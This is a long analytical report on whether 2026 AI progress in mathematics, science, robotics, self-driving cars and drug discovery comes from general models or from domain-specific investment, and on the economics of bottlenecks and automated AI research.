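Most of the year's results cost far less. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science on August 1 and said finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. On October 6 it released papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI said a single agent, given a single prompt, had produced almost every paper, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

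*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000 in compute. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and got a result on about 9 per cent of them. About 63 per cent of those results were full solutions, and another 27 per cent settled special cases. If each failed attempt cost as much as each successful one, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for a problem that specialists had left open.

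One October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more compute than the other results. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20, which he had developed with Claude over about six weeks.

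Many of the other problems were prominent too. According to Leech and colleagues, the October papers include proofs on 90 of the 500 problems that one list ranks highest in all of mathematics. AI models ranked the problems, so the figure only roughly indicates how much mathematicians cared about the answers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this is unprecedented in the history of science.

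Most of the October results were general proofs, and Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can do by searching through a huge number of candidates.

### Were the models built for mathematics?

The companies' statements suggest that these were general models. OpenAI credited its August results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", which it later sold for all kinds of work. It said less about the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, but described that model's performance on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics", as unprecedented and presented the result as a sign of what to expect from upcoming models. This description suggests that the model was not limited to mathematics.

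Mathematicians can also get new results from the public models. Anderson (2026), a professor at Ohio State University, describes the method with some irony in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. A user finds an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pastes it into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, adds a few words of encouragement and waits an hour or two. Anderson recommends including the source file of a relevant paper but no subtle coaching.

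A general-purpose model may still have had special training in mathematics. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many mathematical problems its models were trained on, or how much compute that training took. Mathematics and code were the first tasks that AI companies bought for reinforcement learning, so the amount of mathematical training is unlikely to be small.

### Two ways to read the results

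One reading is that a general model improved, and its mathematics improved as a result. The timing fits this well, since OpenAI had been training its new model for only eight days when the agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof, and its researchers launched the effort partly because they had noticed a sudden improvement. The range of results fits too. The October papers cover most broad areas of mathematics and include a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI seems unlikely to have bought separate practice for each of these specialities. At least within mathematics, then, ability seems to carry over widely from one area to another.

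On the other reading, AI companies put their money where a computer can check the answers, and mathematics is the clearest case. David Karpf argues this in his October 2026 essay *The Infinite Money Trick*. Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) similarly points out that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Mukunda thinks intelligence is applied first where feedback is best, so the remaining problems are those where it is worth less. His examples describe fields rather than a single model, since specialised systems do much of the weather forecasting.

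A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *h*, and it succeeds with probability *p*. The average cost of a correct result is then

(*c* + *h*) / *p*.

If an attempt costs $500, 9.3 per cent of attempts succeed and checking is free, each result costs about $5,400. The cost rises to about $70,000 if a specialist paid $150 an hour has to spend 40 hours checking every attempt, with most of that time spent on failures. A model that could screen out its own failed attempts would reduce this cost, but somebody would have to trust the screening.

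However, the search did not depend on automatic checking. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours and found their proof before GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. The agents had to judge for themselves which half-finished ideas were worth pursuing. They may have learned to do this by practising on thousands of problems with known answers, so the second reading explains how companies train models more convincingly than it explains how the models then work.

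Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but a person or another model still has to check that this statement expresses the original problem. This is easy for the result about the zeta function, because the statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. It is harder when the statement depends on many new definitions.

The two readings are compatible if companies used checkable problems to teach a general skill. To separate them, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, leave mathematics out of one model's reinforcement learning, and give both the same open problems. If the model trained without mathematics solved nearly as many, mathematical skill would have followed from general ability. The experiment would be expensive at this scale, and no company has published one.

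### The same models outside mathematics

Results in other fields are a rougher test, and theoretical physics is a useful comparison because it uses much of the same mathematics. In November the physicist Nathaniel Craig reported progress on the decades-old problem of defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time. According to VentureBeat, Craig supplied a strategy, GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work, and parts of that work were checked in Lean. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

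In the same month Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with Astra using about 400 million tokens. Those tokens would cost at most $20,000 at Astra's public price. Physicists are still arguing about the proposal, whereas the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof the day after its release. This does not show that Astra is worse at physics than at mathematics, because physicists may just need much longer to find out whether it is right. A count of accepted results will therefore tend to make AI look better in fields where checking is fast.

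Software gives some support to the idea of general ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. The task involved much more than writing code, but both the program and the App Store submission had clear pass-or-fail outcomes, so the result is also consistent with progress that comes from spending domain by domain.

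An easily checked result is also not enough to make a model good at something. It is easy to tell who won a game of StarCraft, but the StarCraft-playing programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in an hour nearly always lost to strong human-written ones. This fits the view that models need practice, or at least a lot of time, in domains where companies have had little reason to train them.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

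Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use tasks with an automatic score, such as making a training program run faster. Much of a researcher's work is harder to score, including deciding which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them and when to give up.

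Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI agent on the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted both papers to a leading AI conference but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not find their answers online. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments to answer each question and write its own paper. The researchers then reviewed the agent's work, which they could judge closely because they had spent months on the same question.

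The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, close to the original authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much money remained.

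People at OpenAI did much of what these agents did badly. They noticed that the Euler result had changed which problem looked most promising, moved agents off the other problems and carried ideas between groups. The October results needed far less human direction, since most came from a single prompt. But in each case somebody had already found a question worth asking and stated it precisely. Kirgis and colleagues left that to their agents, and it was a large part of the agents' work.

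The experiment is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limitations but think the papers were too poor for them to have changed the outcome, and have released what they can so that others can judge. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem is unlikely to have been one company's model or a badly designed agent.

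It is harder to show that the gap is growing, because that would require results from open-ended tests at several dates, and Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single period. Those models were also older than GPT-6 Astra, and results in this area go out of date quickly. In August, the newsletter Understanding AI published a guess that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures it tried. In October the rate was about 9 per cent on a list of 4,000. The lists were different, so the figures give only a rough idea of the change, but a failure in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about the models of December. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models.

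More money alone would probably not have saved the two papers. The Navier–Stokes agents had thousands of times as much, but the agents behind the two papers didn't spend what they had. A larger budget could still help if someone used it to run many agents on different approaches, as OpenAI did. Without a checker like Lean, an expert would then again have to spend time choosing the best paper.

The best reply, I think, is that "verifiable" is a matter of degree.

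Experts can write a list of criteria for grading a research paper, as they already do for legal memos, and a second model can apply the list. A company could then train a model on research much as it does on expense claims, though the scores would be less reliable and cost more to produce. If so, the gap reflects the price of a good grader and should narrow wherever companies find one worth paying for. If Amodei is right that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on the others, the gap would narrow even without that spending.

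Lambert's view is closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues. He thinks progress will be rapid, but that AI may not gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. He expects much of the near-term progress to come from using more inference compute with today's tools, which fairly describes the Navier–Stokes run. He makes a partial exception for biology and chemistry, where he thinks models are already superhuman at searching the literature and could connect findings from small communities of scientists who rarely talk to each other.

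The gap also exists within mathematics. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, describe models that can carry out long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, expressed this view in early September, before most of the results described here. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and argues that theorems and proofs were only ever by-products of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding.

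The Riemann proof is an example of what Collas means. Alpöge first released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Others have since produced a version of roughly 76,000 lines, and readable explanations are beginning to appear. A computer could confirm the proof within a day, but mathematicians are still working out why the hypothesis is true.

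## What holds progress back where results are slow, physical or hard to measure?

Checking whether a drug works takes much longer than checking a proof, because a company has to give the drug to patients and wait. According to *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026), clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Even if a model designed a perfect drug in an afternoon, the drug would still have to go through those trials. How much AI speeds up a field therefore depends heavily on how much time goes to steps it can't shorten.

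### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project consists of several tasks, and *x* is the speed at which a team does each one, starting at 1 for every task. Economists often write the output of the whole project as

*Y* = (average of *x*^*r* over all tasks)^(1/*r*).

The number *r* describes how easily one task can make up for another. With *r* = −1, the formula amounts to adding up time. If a machine part takes a week to design and a week to test, software that designs it instantly cuts the total from two weeks to one. The average of 1/*x* falls from 1 to 1/2, so output *Y* only doubles, to 2, even though one of the two tasks is now instant. If the project has ten equal tasks and the software does nine instantly, output rises tenfold, because a tenth of the work is left.

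Software that was 100 times as fast at the nine tasks would raise output 9.2-fold. Further improvement at those nine could bring the gain to at most tenfold, so a larger gain would require speeding up the tenth task.

The limit is higher when tasks can substitute for one another, for example if better simulations make some physical tests unnecessary. With *r* = −1/2, unlimited speed at one of two tasks raises output fourfold instead of twofold, and unlimited speed at nine of ten raises it a hundredfold. When *r* is zero or higher, there is no limit. At *r* = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so software a million times faster at one of two tasks would make the project about half a million times as productive.

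*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) cites estimates of *r* for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1. These estimates come from comparing teams of people, so they may not hold when a machine takes over a task. Jones, an economist, also offers a cruder test from his own field. A computer can do a regression calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

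Charles Jones makes a similar point about computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. He still thinks automating intelligence could well speed up economic growth, but expects "weak links" like these to slow the acceleration.

### Doing more tasks or doing them better

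Benjamin Jones separates the share of research tasks that machines can do from how well they do them. People often combine the two when they talk about more capable AI. Jones's model uses the same formula, usually with *r* = −1, and adds a fixed research budget. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks.

In his examples, people account for two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials account for the rest. If machines can do an unlimited amount of some tasks, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the share of current spending that goes to everything else.

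| What machines become unlimited at | Share of present spending on everything else | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and equipment do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of what they do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of that, and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of that, and 90 per cent of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

These limits are higher than the simple formula gives because a laboratory can move its budget to the tasks that still cost money. If ten tasks cost the same and nine become free, the simple formula gives a tenfold gain. But the laboratory can also spend its whole budget on the last task, which buys ten times as much of it, so progress speeds up a hundredfold.

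This works only if money can speed up the last task. A laboratory with ten times the money can hire ten times as many technicians, but it can't finish a five-year study in six months. When the last task is mostly waiting, the tenfold limit is more realistic.

In this model, progress can't become ten times as fast unless AI takes over roughly half of researchers' tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines also have to become about 100 times as productive, compared with about ten times at 80 per cent. Even if machines took over every task, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold if they were no better on average than they are today.

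Jones concludes that automating a large share of research tasks probably matters much more than doing a few of them brilliantly. This favours a general system over a specialised one such as AlphaFold, which transformed one step of drug research. But a system that works only on a computer can't do tasks such as handling samples and recruiting patients. Jones expects a superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

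His results therefore support the domain-by-domain picture on timing, because each field speeds up at its own rate even if one system does the thinking in all of them. They don't show how AI gets its abilities, because those are an input to the model.

Slow fields also hold back the whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that televisions and food are poor substitutes for health care and education. Because these services have been hard to make more efficient, they have become relatively more expensive and take a larger share of people's income. A tenfold acceleration in software would therefore raise living standards much less than a tenfold acceleration in every field.

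### Self-driving cars

On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith remarks that few people expected AI to threaten mathematicians' work before truck drivers'. Companies have long invested heavily in self-driving vehicles. Google started the project that became Waymo 17 years before Waymo's February 2026 funding round, according to Fortune (2026). That round raised $16 billion, and EVMagz puts the total raised since Waymo became a separate company at about $27 billion.

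The $27 billion is about 400 times the $68 million that practice in accounting would cost in the earlier illustration. The comparison is rough, because the money also has to cover cars and day-to-day operations, and the total leaves out whatever Google spent in the early years. Waymo is probably still losing money. Alphabet's division for Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

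The cars themselves are now very good. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 127 million miles without a human driver and 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. The comparison is the company's own, but it is based on a lot of driving. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

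The service still depends on remote staff, though, who helped the cars about four times per 100 rides over that quarter. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year. From July to September, its cars drove nearly half their California miles without a rider, which is a business problem that better driving won't solve.

It would take a long time to prove how safe even a perfect self-driving car was. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a company's cars had the same death rate, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. The company would therefore need about that many miles without a death before anyone could be reasonably confident that its cars were safer. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, and at that rate 250 million would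 take nearly two years. Making the cars more intelligent would not shorten that time, though adding more cars would. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show an improvement in those.

Waymo's expansion has become much faster. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 14 cities by September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Driving skill evidently carries over from one city to another, so a new city costs far less than the first. But Waymo still has to buy cars and get permission to operate them in each city. California's regulator didn't approve the service in San Diego and Sacramento until August.

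Driving is a good example of domain-by-domain spending, but the next physical skill may cost less to develop. Google started working on self-driving cars long before general models could describe a street scene or predict what a person at the kerb was about to do. A company starting today could build on such a model and might need much less practice on the road.

### Robots

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, but most repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one job. Researchers now train models to control robots, and they disagree about whether to train one model for each machine or a single model for many. Comparing these approaches directly tests whether progress in the physical world comes from working domain by domain or from building one general system.

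In 2023 Google DeepMind and its academic partners pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They trained a single model on a mixture of these recordings and compared it with models that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories with little data, the shared model succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, a shared model of the same size was no better than the specialised one, but a much larger shared model, which had also learned from text and images on the web, did better. The larger model could also perform some skills that its own robot had never practised but another robot had.

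This transfer between robots with different arms and cameras supports the view that progress comes from a general system. But most of the tasks were simple, such as picking up and moving objects, and the specialised models struggled most where they had little training data. A general model may have less of an advantage in a factory that can collect plenty of data by recording one job all day.

More recent work suggests that variety in training matters for robots, as it does for software agents. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from their training data. After training in about 100 homes, its model did roughly as well in a new home as a model that had practised there. This shows that the robots could cope with unfamiliar rooms, but they still made plenty of mistakes, and the result doesn't establish that they were ready to clean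 houses. Investors put another $600 million into the company that November.

Data is the main difficulty, because the internet has hardly any records of the forces and joint movements involved in folding a shirt. Hypothetically, a company could pay operators $30 an hour to steer robots through household tasks. A million hours would cost $30 million in wages, and 500 robots at $50,000 each would add $25 million. The $55 million total is less than the cost of the accounting practice in the earlier illustration. But the robots would need a year to collect the data, working 2,000 hours each, whereas an AI company can run a thousand copies of a coding task in an afternoon. Nobody knows whether a million hours of data would be enough.

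If each new household task needed as much new data as the first, robotics would progress domain by domain. Experiments with many robots and many homes suggest that later tasks should need less, at least when they resemble earlier ones.

### Drug discovery

AI has sped up the early stages of drug research. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, and a molecule that does this is called a binder. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, designing a new binder used to take months for each target protein. Specialised machine-learning models cut this to days or weeks of expert work, and general models like Claude can now help with much of that work. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

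The designs have improved too. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had it design 12 binders, which are molecules meant to attach to a particular target. Half were hits, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 per cent, as Deutscher reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026). With only 12 molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. Even 20 per cent would be better than usual, though the comparison would be unfair if Anthropic chose easier targets. However, a molecule can attach firmly to its target and still be useless or harmful as a drug.

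Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five years of research and then seven of trials. If AI did all the research instantly, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be 1.7 times as fast. This would be a great improvement, but far smaller than the change in mathematics.

AI could also make more trials succeed. Most drugs fail in trials. Suppose one in ten succeeds and better models raise this to two in ten. Companies would then need half as many attempts for each successful drug, and the cost would fall a lot. Many companies are trying this with a method called "lab in the loop", in which a model's predictions guide experiments and the results improve the model. pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company* explains that these companies hope to confirm they have the right biological target before trials begin. Each successful drug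 would still spend seven years in trials.

Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, argues that intelligence is often not the main bottleneck in medicine. Part of the evidence is Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved enormously. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies may have found the easiest drugs first, and the decline might have been even steeper without better tools. Teslo also notes that the decline has eased in the past decade, partly because better knowledge of genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work.

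The case of "baby KJ" is more convincing. Doctors saved this infant with a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. The scientists know how to make a similar treatment for the next child, but manufacturing it costs too much, partly because of regulatory requirements. A more intelligent system might find a cheaper way to manufacture it, but couldn't change the rules by itself.

Teslo would rather speed up trials, and points to China as evidence that this works. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that big Western drug companies make, up from none a decade ago. Faster trials are only one possible reason, since Chinese science has also grown quickly. Trials also produce the data on human patients needed to train future models, a benefit that would matter even more with better AI.

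### Can AI cure most diseases within a decade?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on American television in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. Amodei made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but his timeline begins when very powerful AI arrives. He expected 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in the five to ten years after that, including treatments for most diseases.

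The length of trials is the most obvious problem for Hassabis's date. A decade from his remark is 2035, so if trials keep taking seven years, companies would have to start the successful ones by 2028. They would need promising drugs for most diseases by then, and several for each disease if most drugs still fail.

Amodei considers this objection in the same essay, in a passage that Jones quotes at the start of his paper. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He argues that AI could act as a biologist who plans the whole research programme and directs the experiments, as well as analysing data. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, produce much of the progress in biology, so AI that made such discoveries more often could have a large effect. He also expects shorter trials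 for drugs that work very well. The first COVID-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in less than a year, partly because they were highly effective and so many people were catching the disease.

This is a good argument for large gains, but vaccines against a fast-spreading virus are an unusually favourable case. Researchers can't show in nine months that a drug delays dementia by ten years. They could instead measure an early sign of the disease, such as a protein in the blood, but they would first need to know that changing the sign also changes the disease, and finding that out has often required long trials.

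Amodei's forecast is also roughly the tenfold acceleration that Jones analyses. In Jones's model with *r* = −1, even millions of AI geniuses could not achieve it if more than half of human researchers' tasks had to take place outside a computer. So the forecast depends partly on whether AI can run laboratories as well as it can plan experiments.

### Where the money went in 2026

Anthropic now has its own laboratory for physical biology experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said that real laboratory work is still the final test in biology and will be for some time, according to Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026). He also said the life sciences are among the company's biggest investments in staff and resources. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up whose work will help it build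 drug development tools, reportedly for about $400 million in stock.

This is domain-by-domain spending by a company whose chief executive expects one general system to be able to do nearly everything. But Anthropic wants the laboratory for speed and first-hand experience, and doesn't seem to be buying it because Claude knows too little biology. In one job advertisement, the company gives its goal as making progress in the life sciences ten times as fast. Even a general system that understood biology better than anyone would need somewhere to do experiments.

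Anthropic also wants Claude to direct laboratory robots. Deutscher expects Claude to use the company's Model Hardware Standard, which lets it control instruments, notice errors and write scripts to coordinate several machines. If the standard works with most instruments, Anthropic won't have to pay separately to connect Claude to each one. Kauderer-Abrams says laboratory automation is at a very early stage, so it is too soon to know how much of the work this will cover.

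The start-up Discovery Loop is trying to automate experiments in many fields with one method. Jeff Dean and three other researchers from Google founded it in August 2026. In December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. It intends to automate machine-learning research first, use the results to improve its own systems, and then move on to any "learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, including developing better medicines.

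Drug Target Review contrasts this plan with today's AI tools for drug research, which many scientists find fragmented because each model does a single task. Discovery Loop's ambition is closer to the general-system picture, but the domain-by-domain picture predicts its choice to start with machine learning, where experiments are quick and have clear scores. Dean reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, or roughly 50 a day since the company started. These loops have improved the company's models and infrastructure, but they don't show that the method will work in medicine, where one answer can take years and the whole $1.2 billion would pay for trials of about one drug.

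### Would a much more capable system remove these limits?

Some slow experiments are necessary only because people can't predict their results. Drug companies run trials that fail because nobody can predict how the human body will respond to a new molecule. A system that predicted this well would make many of those trials unnecessary. But regulators would want evidence that its predictions were right before they let it replace a trial, and that evidence could come only from completed trials. The need for trials would therefore fall gradually, and probably sooner for familiar kinds of drugs than for new ones.

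Other limits may not depend on intelligence. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin's argument that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts". Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow into huge prediction errors. Smith still thinks AI could transform the economy, because people can make as many copies of it as they have chips for and it can handle far more data than a person. He suggests AI may find patterns in turbulence or the economy that are too complicated for people to understand but regular enough to use. This is speculative, but something similar has happened with language. Linguists never found simple rules that let a computer write good prose, but a model trained on enough text learned to do it.

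Smith's example is the mirrors in chip-making machines, which the German company Zeiss makes so well partly because hundreds of its employees know small tricks that nobody has written down. Smith imagines other manufacturers giving their workers smart glasses and gloves, and putting sensors throughout the plant, so that AI can learn from everything the workers do and suggest improvements. A general system could make this much faster than decades of trial and error, but each manufacturer would still have to buy the sensors, record its own workers and test the suggestions on its own machines.

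Regulation is harder to classify. An employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be so persuasive that political obstacles would hardly matter. Teslo doubts this, citing housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have had the technology to do better for decades. Relying on AI persuasion to change safety rules would also be worrying. Governments could shorten trials or accept different evidence without superintelligence, so the speed of medical progress depends partly on decisions that people could make now.

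A much more capable system would probably reduce what companies spend on intellectual work in each domain, and robots that could use ordinary tools would reduce what they spend on equipment. If the same robot could prepare both protein samples and battery materials, a laboratory could enter a new field for little more than the price of the materials. Progress in physical work would then depend more on general systems, which is why progress in robotics matters more for this question than progress in cars or drugs. But battery researchers would still have to charge and discharge cells thousands of times to see how long they lasted, and drug companies would still have to follow patients for years.

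## Could automated AI research produce general superintelligence without work in each domain?

AI research has few of the delays that slow medicine and battery design. Most experiments run on computers, many finish within days, and researchers can measure the results. If AI systems took over this work, they could improve their successors without waiting for patient trials or materials tests. Most people who expect a single general system think it will come from automated AI research.

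Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that automated AI research could produce superintelligence. A leading company then had a few hundred researchers and engineers, and he imagined it running more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so ten years at that rate would make them about 100,000 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner thought the automated researchers could probably make that much progress in one year.

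Whether better algorithms remove the need for work in each domain depends on what the researchers find. If they discover how to make a model learn a new job from a few dozen examples, a company could use it in insurance or shipbuilding without buying practice material for either. If they only find cheaper ways to train today's kind of model, the company would still need that material.

### Speeding up or fizzling out

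Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. For AI, let *A* be the level of the software, meaning how much a company can do with a fixed amount of compute. Its growth rate is

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^*p* × *A*^(−*b*).

*L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

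While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*p*−*b*), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b*−*p*) times as long as the one before.

The table uses *p* = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

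| | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% shorter | About 23% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2 months | 26 months |
| Time for ten doublings, or about a 1,000-fold gain | 2.5 years | 10 years |

A modest difference in *b* therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown. In the first case the doubling times add up to only five years, after which *A* would in theory be infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this can happen only if the time to complete each loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new generation of AI took at least a month to train, there could be no more than 12 a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which would be fast enough to cause concern.

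Progress speeds up if the ratio *p*/*b* is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. Other estimates of the gain in efficiency range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining alone at the frontier to tenfold for all of AI training. With research effort tripling, these would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1, so the data do not settle whether the ratio is above 1.

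AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, each point would have raised their productivity by only about 9 per cent.

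The 9 per cent figure is an average, though, and the loop may have become stronger. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the figure for the last 4 points would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

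The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' other figures, this would mean those 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is far below what Anthropic's staff report, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and faster coding does not speed up whole research projects as much. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

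### Whether compute limits the research

Automated researchers would still have to run experiments to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10 per cent. If the hardware were fixed, a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

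The size of this problem depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that a company with no extra compute needs four times the labour to double its research effort. Research effort then grows only with the square root of *A*. With *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, instead of 7 per cent less time.

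However, more efficient software also lets researchers run many experiments with less compute, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. These gains help less with techniques that work only in very large training runs. But researchers may have found so many of these techniques because their companies kept buying more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with fixed hardware would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit that hardware.

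The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming.

Hardware would not stay fixed for long. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two more feedback loops: in one, AI improves chip designs, and in the other, it helps to manufacture more chips. These would start more gradually than the software loop but could lead to very fast progress even if that loop stalled. They depend on factories, power stations and permission to build. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

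### One software level or many

The standard model has a single *A*, which already assumes much of the general-system picture. When *A* doubles, the AI gets better at research. The equation doesn't require it to get better at medicine and diplomacy too, though readers naturally suppose that it does.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow ability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad ability, which produces most economic value. The loop needs only narrow ability. For example, every doubling of *A* might add 5 points to a system's score in algorithm design. In hospital management, the first doubling might also add 5 points, but each later one would add half as much as the one before. After ten doublings, the system would have gained 50 points in algorithm design but only about 10 in hospital management, so its developers would see explosive progress in their own work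 while a hospital would see a modest improvement.

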